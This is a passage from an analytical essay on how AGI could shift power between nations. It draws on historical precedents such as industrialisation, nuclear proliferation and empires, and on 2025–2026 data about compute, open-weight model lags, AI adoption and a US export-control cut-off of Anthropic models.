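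AGI might still produce a larger rise than the steam engine did. About half of Britain's gain after 1700 came from its growing share of the world's population, which rose from 1.4% to 2.5%, and AGI could add workers much faster than births can. Britain's share also rose more steeply in manufacturing, where the new machines were used, from 1.9% of world output in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. This twelvefold rise still left more than three quarters of manufacturing in other countries. The industrial revolution is weak evidence for Davidson's factor of eight, though that factor may be right for AI.

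Britain's lead did not last either. The American economy was almost as large as the British one by 1870 and more than twice as large by 1913, when Germany's was also slightly larger than Britain's. By then the United States had also passed Britain in industrial output per person, though Germany had not. On an index in which Britain in 1900 is 100, the United States had reached 126 by 1913, Britain 115 and Germany 85, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes the American and German overtaking of Britain more to workers leaving agriculture and to changes in services than to gains on Britain in manufacturing productivity.

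British output grew only about 2% a year between 1820 and 1870, so a follower could take 30 years to build railways and train engineers and still catch up. A follower that slow could not catch up with a leader whose output doubled every two years unless its own learning sped up as well.

### Why Asia fell behind

China's and India's shares of world output fell sharply during the same period, although neither economy shrank. Between 1820 and 1913, China's total output rose by about 6% while its output per person fell by 8%. India's share halved, but its output per person rose by about a quarter under a foreign government that Indians could not refuse.

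India's share of world industrial output fell from about 25% in 1750 to 2% in 1900, according to *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004). Clingingsmith and Williamson think the decline began before British factories mattered. As the Mughal empire broke up, farming became less productive, which raised grain prices and, in turn, weavers' wages. Indian textiles fell from 38% of the West African trade in the 1730s to 22% in the 1780s. After about 1810, cheap factory cloth took the remaining export markets and much of the home market.

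Britain also took wealth out of India without paying for it, but this mattered less than nationalist historians supposed. The net transfer peaked at around £1 million a year between 1784 and 1792, which was under 2% of British industrial output and probably a similar share of India's. Clingingsmith and Williamson conclude that the transfer's later decline could have had only a small effect on Indian industry.

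Indian nationalists also blamed the lack of tariffs. In 1885, Indian tariffs averaged 3%, compared with about 30% in the United States and Latin America. But tariffs are an incomplete explanation. Latin America's did not make it an industrial power, and Japan industrialised under treaties that held most of its tariffs near 5% until 1899. Japan governed itself, so it could import machines, hire foreign engineers and build schools for its own purposes. A country that depends on foreign AI but still governs itself would be closer to Japan's position than to India's.

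### How fast technologies spread, and how deeply

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. The telephone took 51 years, the personal computer 14, the internet six and 4G mobile networks two. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, so recent technologies that need a lot of equipment can still spread slowly.

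The method separates when a technology arrives from how much a country then uses it. In simplified form, the curve for one technology in one country is:

log of use = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so the bend in the curve shows when it arrived. The curve's height, b₁, reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. If two otherwise identical countries get the telephone in the same year but one always has half as many telephones, they have the same D, and their values of b₁ differ by ln 2, or about 0.69.

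Adoption lags between rich and poor countries have shrunk, but differences in how much they use each technology have not. Fink and colleagues find that, after adjusting for income, developing economies use a typical technology 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The figure is about 24% for cars and 44% for the internet. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for newer ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) attributes 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these changes in lags and use.

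Mobile networks look like an exception, but the data count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. By this measure, developing economies score 110% for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, which Fink and colleagues interpret as leapfrogging. A similar measure for AI would count everyone with a connection good enough to open a chatbot.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of technology adoption converge by about 4% a year on average, which halves a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones, so the rate for the newer technologies must be between 4% and 12%.

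These rates are slow enough to change the outcome in Sytsma's flywheel, in which wider use of AI improves the technology and better technology widens its use. In the earlier numerical example, the deployment gap closed by 20% a year on its own, and the leader's advantage faded because λxλz was 0.028, above the βρ of 0.02. At a rate of 4%, λxλz falls to 0.0056, and at 12% it is 0.017, so the lead grows in both cases. Two rich blocs would probably converge faster than the world as a whole, and AI may spread faster than tractors did. Still, diffusion would have to be considerably faster than its historical average to keep the powers level.

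### Ding's case for adoption over invention

In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity only after a long period of diffusion, so the advantage goes to countries whose institutions help them adopt these technologies widely. The usual theory is that a country becomes dominant by monopolising a few new, fast-growing industries, and Ding thinks scholars of rising powers have paid too much attention to who invents things. In his view, Britain's lead in steam-age industries mattered less than its large number of mechanics who could put machines to use elsewhere in the economy.

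In a hypothetical example, a country raises productivity by 30% in its most advanced industry, which is 5% of its economy, so total output rises by 1.5%. A rival that raises productivity by only 10%, but across 60% of its economy, gains 6%.

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* claims that adoption across many sectors determines which nations rise, a point Wellisz (2024) highlights in a review of the book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*. Ding's best evidence comes from the United States. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, the industries usually credited with American leadership, according to a *New Yorker* summary on the publisher's page for the book.

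If Ding is right about AI, a middle power could gain more from retraining staff at its hospitals and manufacturers to use it than from building a frontier model. That is encouraging for Germany, Japan or South Korea, but less so for poorer states, because Comin and colleagues found that countries that rank high in adopting one technology tend to rank high in adopting others.

However, Ding's theory explains which great power overtakes another, and the historical cases are few. The United States was already a huge independent state when it adopted other people's inventions. A country that had built power stations in 1900 could also keep running them without the approval of the inventor's government, whereas a user of a closed AI model needs its maker's continuing consent. Ding's successful countries also had unusually many engineers. AGI could do engineers' work, which would help countries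 that lack engineers but remove the advantage of countries that have them.

### Nuclear weapons

The spread of nuclear weapons shows that a technology can be widely understood but held by few states. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The difficulty of designing a bomb does not explain why there are so few. In the mid-1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and they produced a credible design within about three years.

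Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make, and the factories that make them are hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors check their civilian reactors and fuel. Many states that could have built a bomb had an ally that protected them and could threaten to withdraw that protection. Under heavy American pressure, South Korea gave up plans in the 1970s to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

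A four-year nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dominate the world. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and a war to stop the Soviet programme would have meant fighting the Red Army in Europe. Once the Soviet Union had some bombs, being behind mattered less, because a few dozen old weapons can deter an attack almost as well as thousands of new ones. Countries that develop AI late may be at a greater disadvantage than countries that developed nuclear weapons late.

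Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of plutonium because they are scarce physical objects that few plants can make. If governments controlled chips as tightly as plutonium, many countries could know how to train a frontier model and still be unable to do it. But Germany loses little income by having no nuclear weapons, whereas it might lose a great deal by having no AGI. A non-proliferation treaty for AGI would therefore have to offer reliable access to AGI's benefits to the states that gave up building it. The nuclear treaty did promise help with civilian nuclear energy, but a reactor is easier to transfer permanently than access to a model.

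### Britain's informal empire

John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953) that historians had overlooked much of the British empire by studying only the colonies. In their account, Victorian governments preferred to secure markets through treaties, loans and occasional naval force, and annexed territory mainly where those methods failed. Britain wanted customers for its manufactures, food and raw materials for its cities, and safe places to invest.

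Argentina was one such place. It was independent, but British investors owned most of its railways, and Britain bought nearly all its chilled beef. When Britain threatened to buy more from its empire, Argentina agreed in 1933 to cut tariffs on British goods and treat British companies favourably to keep its share of the British market. The historian D. C. M. Platt objected that British governments had seldom intervened for their traders in nineteenth-century Latin America, and that Gallagher and Robinson had mistaken ordinary commerce for control. His objection fits Argentina better than China, where the Royal Navy forced open the ports and the treaties that followed held Chinese tariffs at about 5%.

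Argentina escaped its dependence on Britain after the Second World War. Britain had bought Argentine food on credit during the war, and Juan Perón's government used much of what Britain owed to buy the British-owned railways in 1948. In the exchange about Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo compared robots that American AI might build in Germany to the mines, plantations and railways that Europeans built in Africa, the Americas and India. He doubted that anything like decolonisation would follow after AGI. The Argentine case gives him some support. Argentina gained control of its railways only after a war with another great power had drained Britain's finances, and a leader whose economy had outgrown all others might never be short of money.

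### The Soviet bloc

Moscow wanted territory between itself and the West, with governments that would obey it. At first it also wanted goods, so it took factories and equipment from East Germany as reparations and bought Polish coal at a fraction of the world price.

Wealth may later have flowed the other way, from the Soviet Union to its Eastern European allies. In *Soviet Subsidization of Trade with Eastern Europe* (1983), the economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous estimated that the Soviet Union gave up tens of billions of dollars in the 1970s by selling its allies cheap oil and raw materials and overpaying for their manufactured goods. They saw this as payment for military and political loyalty.

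Their estimate depends on what East European machines were worth. Suppose Moscow traded oil worth 100 on the world market for a Bulgarian machine. The subsidy was 50 if Western buyers would have paid 50 for the machine, but only 10 if they would have paid 90. Critics such as Franklyn Holzman and Josef Brada accepted that the terms favoured Eastern Europe but doubted that Moscow had chosen them to reward loyalty. A closed trading bloc distorts prices, and a member that exports fuel can lose from this even if no one intended to subsidise the other members.

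Moscow used force as well as subsidies to keep dependent states in its bloc, whether or not it meant the subsidies to buy loyalty. When Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact in November 1956, Soviet tanks put down the revolution within days, and Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Yugoslavia had broken away in 1948, when it had its own army and no Soviet garrison, and it soon received Western aid. Most of the others could leave only in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use force. From 1991 they had to pay world prices for Soviet oil, which made a deep recession worse. A dependent state may therefore be unable to leave even if it is subsidised, and it can lose the subsidy if it does leave.

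### American alliances and Suez

The United States wanted bases near the Soviet Union, partners in containing it, and open markets. Many West European governments asked for American protection, and the historian Geir Lundestad called the result "empire by invitation". The United States was more coercive in Latin America, where the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president in 1954.

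The United States could also coerce a major ally without using force. In autumn 1956, Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower opposed the invasion. Investors sold sterling, and Britain lost $279 million of its reserves in November alone. The United States blocked British access to the International Monetary Fund and held back emergency oil until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the fund approved $1.3 billion in support.

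Britain had tested an atomic bomb four years earlier, but this made no difference because nobody could believe that it would threaten nuclear war over a loan. France was in a stronger financial position because it had arranged credit from the International Monetary Fund in October, before the attack, but it could not continue the campaign without Britain. The two governments drew opposite conclusions. Britain moved closer to the United States, while France built its own nuclear force. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and expelled American troops, but it remained in the alliance.

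France lost unusually little by leaving. It had its own nuclear weapons by then, and the United States still wanted it as an ally against the Soviet Union. A middle power can therefore learn less from this case about how a dominant state would behave if it had no rival left.

### When a state is no longer needed

The three centres wanted labour and its products, markets, resources, bases and loyal governments, in different proportions. AGI with robots would reduce the need for foreign workers and customers sooner than the need for minerals. Bases would keep their value too, because the usefulness of a radar station or port depends on its location. A centre with a rival also has reason to hold land it has no other use for, to keep the rival out.

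Some states have been worse off after a patron lost interest in them. The Soviet Union had bought Cuban sugar at high prices and supplied Cuba with cheap oil. As that support ended, Cuban output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993. In 1968 Britain announced that it would stop protecting the small Gulf states that now form the United Arab Emirates, because it could no longer afford the garrison and expected to be able to buy oil without one. Local rulers offered to pay for the troops to stay, but Britain refused. On 30 November 1971, the day before British protection ended, Iran seized three islands that two of the states claimed.

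The treatment of the Cherokee in the south-eastern United States is a grimmer precedent. White settlers wanted Cherokee land, much of it for cotton, but did not need Cherokee labour because planters had enslaved workers to farm it. Although the Cherokee had treaties and won a Supreme Court ruling against Georgia in 1832, the federal government expelled about 16,000 of them in 1838 and 1839. By a common estimate, some 4,000 died. Robots could likewise let a dominant state exploit land without needing the people who live on it, though the parallel is loose because modern states have recognised borders, armies and sometimes nuclear weapons.

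Rival powers sometimes leave a small country alone. In 1955 the Soviet Union and the three Western powers ended their occupation of Austria because each side cared more about denying the country to the other than about keeping its own zone. Austria then declared itself neutral. Two competing AI blocs might treat some countries the same way, but a single dominant state would not have this reason to leave them alone.

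A country's prospects would therefore depend on what it still had that a dominant state wanted, and on how easily that state could take it. A country with few minerals and an unimportant location would mostly risk being neglected. Chile has copper and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has cobalt, so they would have more to sell, but also more reason to fear a buyer that did not need their people.

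## Measurements of who makes, holds and uses AI today

The American lead over China is overwhelming in money, large in chips and modest in finished models. Other countries account for very little of any of the three, but several make parts that both leaders need, and in some a larger share of people use AI than in the United States.

### Chips and the companies that own them

AI chips differ so much in power that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. The unit leaves out memory and software, both critical to real performance according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

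The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of each year's new compute rose from 60% to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but these were weaker. If many countries share the 18% of compute outside the United States and China, the effective number of poles in compute is about 1.9.

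The Chinese figure is the least certain. In an earlier count limited to large clusters of chips, Epoch AI put China at 15% of world computing performance in May 2025 and the United States at about three quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total.

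Those figures imply about 2 million H100-equivalents in China. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Two of its writers independently reached nearly the same number, one by counting the chips China could have obtained and the other by working back from what Chinese models need, but they are confident only in the order of magnitude. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 16% on ChinaTalk's figure. That share is rough, because world capacity grows so fast that a few months' difference between the two counts would change it.

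The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold. A country that held 10% of the world's compute and bought nothing for a year would then hold 4%. Past purchases therefore do little to preserve a country's share, and a latecomer with enough money and a willing seller could build a large share within two years.

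Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent their chips, so the companies that own chips are often not the ones using them. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of those that other organisations used.

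China's own chips don't yet close its gap in AI compute. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of compute, at least on paper, because Nvidia's official exports to China paused. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

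### Money, models and what copying is worth

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*, drawing on the Stanford AI Index). These figures exaggerate the gap because much of the Chinese money comes from government-run funds. Capital spending is a better guide because it counts what companies spend, whatever the source of the money. Goldman Sachs projected $764 billion for the five largest American cloud companies in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The Chinese total is growing slightly faster, at a little over 80% a year against about 76%, but at those rates it would take decades to catch up.

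The United States and China are much closer in counts of notable models. One count for 2025 has 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch data, has 104, 62 and 9. The totals depend on the definition of notable, but the American lead over China is about 1.7 to 1 in both. These counts give a small specialised model the same weight as a frontier one. In a chart by Poleg that weights the models in Epoch's database by training compute, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. South Korea's eight or nine models show that it has capable engineers, but not that it could replace an American supplier.

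| Measure | United States | China | US relative to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies, 2026 (projected) | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 |
| AI compute received since 2022 | 72% of world | about 10% of world | 7 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 1.7 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 | 0.1 |

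Copying explains part of the difference between the rows for compute and models. Heffernan cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that starts from an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute. That advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, cuts that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months.

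This is a rare measurement of what Davidson and Kokotajlo argue about, and at today's pace it supports Davidson's view, because followers who copy have halved the lead. It also shows how much ground those followers could lose if the copying stops. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and tighter American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips.

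### How large the frontier premium is

Most measurements of the frontier premium are in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index, finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score, and counts the days since. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337, while the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

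The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that wanted an open-weight model but refused Chinese ones would have to use one about three months older than the best Chinese model. The 177-day lag is the more relevant figure for a close American ally.

Other general measures give somewhat longer lags than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would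 catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the curbs on distillation and chip rental have tightened since.

Harder or less familiar tests show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably closer to what a user would experience. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi likewise thought Moonshot's previous model did better on benchmarks than in practice, and put it about six months behind.

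In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, where the closed frontier was six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Models that far behind can still help attackers target people whose software is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

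By Mozilla's figure, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time shrank to one month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long. Thezvi makes this point about the present, writing that the lag is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

All these comparisons use models that the public can buy. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had used a model internally for three months before releasing it, Kimi's true lag would be about six months instead of three. The longer lag would make little difference to a hospital in Lyon, which could not have bought the unreleased model from anyone. But the extra months could be decisive in AI research and the work of intelligence agencies, the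 uses that would matter most at the start of an intelligence explosion.

The lag in months also doesn't show how much money a country would lose by falling back on open models, which its government would weigh before refusing a demand. Prices give a rough idea. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that by late 2025 open models were processing nearly a third of the tokens (the units of text that models read and write). Together these figures suggest that customers paid about 12 times as much for a closed token as for an open one. They wouldn't have paid that much if open models had served them equally well. But they paid it only for work they thought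 needed a closed model, so the loss to a whole economy would be far smaller than the 12-fold price difference suggests.

### What falling prices do for followers

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Costs have fallen more slowly by other measures. Business Standard reported that Mozilla found the price of text from a model as good as GPT-4 fell 50-fold over three years, or a little under fourfold a year.

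If costs fall 13-fold a year, a job that costs the leader $1,000 today will cost about $530 in three months and $280 in six. A follower that waits therefore pays much less for the same ability. *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (Hindustan Times) gives the average cost per task in one set of tests in July 2026 as $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's best system. Competition between hosts lowers the price further, because anyone with the chips can sell access to an open-weight model. The cheapest outside provider charged $0.18 per million tokens for a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek sold at $0.28.

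Spending at the frontier keeps rising, and none of this makes it cheaper to be there. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models sharply cut the cost of a task once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A middle power could use open models to do most known tasks cheaply and still never be the first to develop a new weapon or drug.

It would also need the hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $2.6 million, which a health ministry could afford but a clinic could not. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware. Even so, Epoch AI found in August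 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, so a country with few chips can still run AI, though it will lag behind the frontier.

### Inputs that neither leader controls alone

According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, including those in American data centres. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Japanese companies make much of the world's silicon wafers and most of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography.

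China's attempts to replace these suppliers show how long a chokepoint can last against a determined rich country. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, reports that in September 2026 SMIC, China's main foundry, got working chips from its most advanced process an estimated 26% of the time, against 90% at TSMC. SMIC must therefore make about three and a half times as many chips to get the same number that work. A Chinese lithography machine announced in 2023, several generations behind ASML's best, has never gone into use. Memory is the bottleneck in Huawei's production, but the Chinese company CXMT is catching up. It earned 9.5% of world revenue from ordinary memory chips in the second quarter of 2026 and has started making a recent type of high-bandwidth memory on a small scale. On this evidence, South Korea's position in memory looks less secure than the Netherlands'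 in lithography.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. The United States is still substantially exposed, since a war over Taiwan would stop most of the supply to both countries.

China's strength is in physical production. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. It also added more than eight times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan, who thinks energy will decide the contest. But China does not yet have enough chips to use this power. Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. The United States may soon have the opposite problem, as Morgan Stanley expects American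 data centres to be short of about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028.

Robots matter more for AGI than for today's chatbots, because how fast a leader in software could build more factories depends partly on how many robots it starts with. Robot installations are an imperfect measure of this capacity, since a robot arm that welds the same joint all day is far from a general-purpose worker. Still, they suggest that the country with the second-best models might be the first to use AGI for physical work on a large scale.

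### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States came 24th, with 28%. The average was about 25% in the richer "Global North" and 14% in the "Global South". In these figures, a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

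Anthropic's index of September 2025 comes closer to measuring how intensively each country uses AI. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index covers only Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, and both companies' figures are about a year old. Still, the gap in use between rich and poor countries resembles the gap Fink and colleagues found for earlier technologies.

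Chinese models have spread inside the United States. In May 2026, OpenRouter's customers used about as many tokens from the top Chinese laboratories as from the top American ones. The Hindustan Times reported that in June, use of the American models rose by two thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which would have given the Chinese models about 64% of the two groups' total. By August, 60% of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes that figure from a congressional report, which also describes how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use such models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

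OpenRouter's data omit companies that run open models on their own machines, whose inclusion would raise the open share, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose inclusion would lower it. In Mozilla's survey, 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, so many evidently use both. The congressional report warns of growing dependence on China. Uren is more worried that American laboratories will lose customers to models that are good enough and far cheaper. Anysphere keeps its copy of Kimi whatever the Chinese government does, but the government could stop Moonshot from publishing the next version. The damage would then depend on whether Ergo or another American open model had caught up.

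### Call centres and the first effects on jobs

Call centres are an early test of whether AI will take away the exports that poorer countries make with cheap labour. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

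In the Philippines, however, the industry's association says that its contact centres and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of about 3% on a workforce of roughly 1.8 million. The association has reason to sound optimistic, but the two reports can both be right. Its figure also counts back-office work such as accounting, and companies that cut expensive staff in the United States may send some of the remaining calls to the Philippines. If so, the Philippines would gain jobs while AI still requires some human help, then lose them once it doesn't.

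Headcount may be the wrong measure, because Korinek and Stiglitz predict that automation will lower the price of what poor countries sell, and that could happen while employment is still rising. A Filipino call-centre agent who handles only the calls a chatbot couldn't resolve might earn more than before because the work is harder, or less because many agents elsewhere are looking for jobs. Revelio's finding that people who leave usually earn less is some evidence for lower pay, but it covers only those who left.

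### Where the concentration lies

Exports of AI-related goods, a broad category that runs from chips to networking equipment, came to $3.8 trillion in 2025. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* reports an estimate by the insurer Allianz Trade that China supplied 18% of them, Taiwan 12% and Hong Kong 11%. Many of Hong Kong's exports only pass through its port, but even if they are all counted as China's, the effective number of poles is at least five, compared with 1.9 for compute. So production of frontier AI is concentrated in two countries, while the supply of its inputs and the use of its results are spread over many. A government that wants to refuse a demand can threaten to withhold inputs its country supplies, but it has more to lose if its country relies heavily on a single foreign supplier's AI. By that standard, the Emirates, with the highest rate of use in the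 world, have more to lose from a cut-off than Nigeria does.

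## How governments have used access to AI since 2025

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips for years before it used export controls to decide who could use an American AI model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a general rule on exports of AI technology, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. Since then, US officials have mostly decided case by case, through licences, bilateral deals and letters to individual companies. A published rule lets a foreign government see in advance what it can buy, whereas under case-by-case decisions it has to ask, and US officials can ask for something in return.

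### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Glasswing included partners in other countries, so a few foreign organisations might get the less restricted version, but only if Anthropic, an American company, chose them.

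A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government security tests. Anthropic was on poor terms with parts of the government, and the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026), though the dispute had seemed to be easing.

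On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Officials feared that people could get around the safeguards and use the models for hacking. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the weakness in the safeguards was minor and that other developers' models could do the same things. Because it could not tell which users were foreign, it complied by switching both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

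On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On the same day OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step.

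The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned more slowly and went first to American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad.

The directive's legal basis was uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Mayer Brown, notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, did not count as an export. A bill that passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Legion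 LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, and the case was still open when the department withdrew the directive. Anthropic had complied the day it was issued, so Washington evidently had in practice the kind of power over a hub that Farrell and Newman describe, but no court had confirmed its legal authority.

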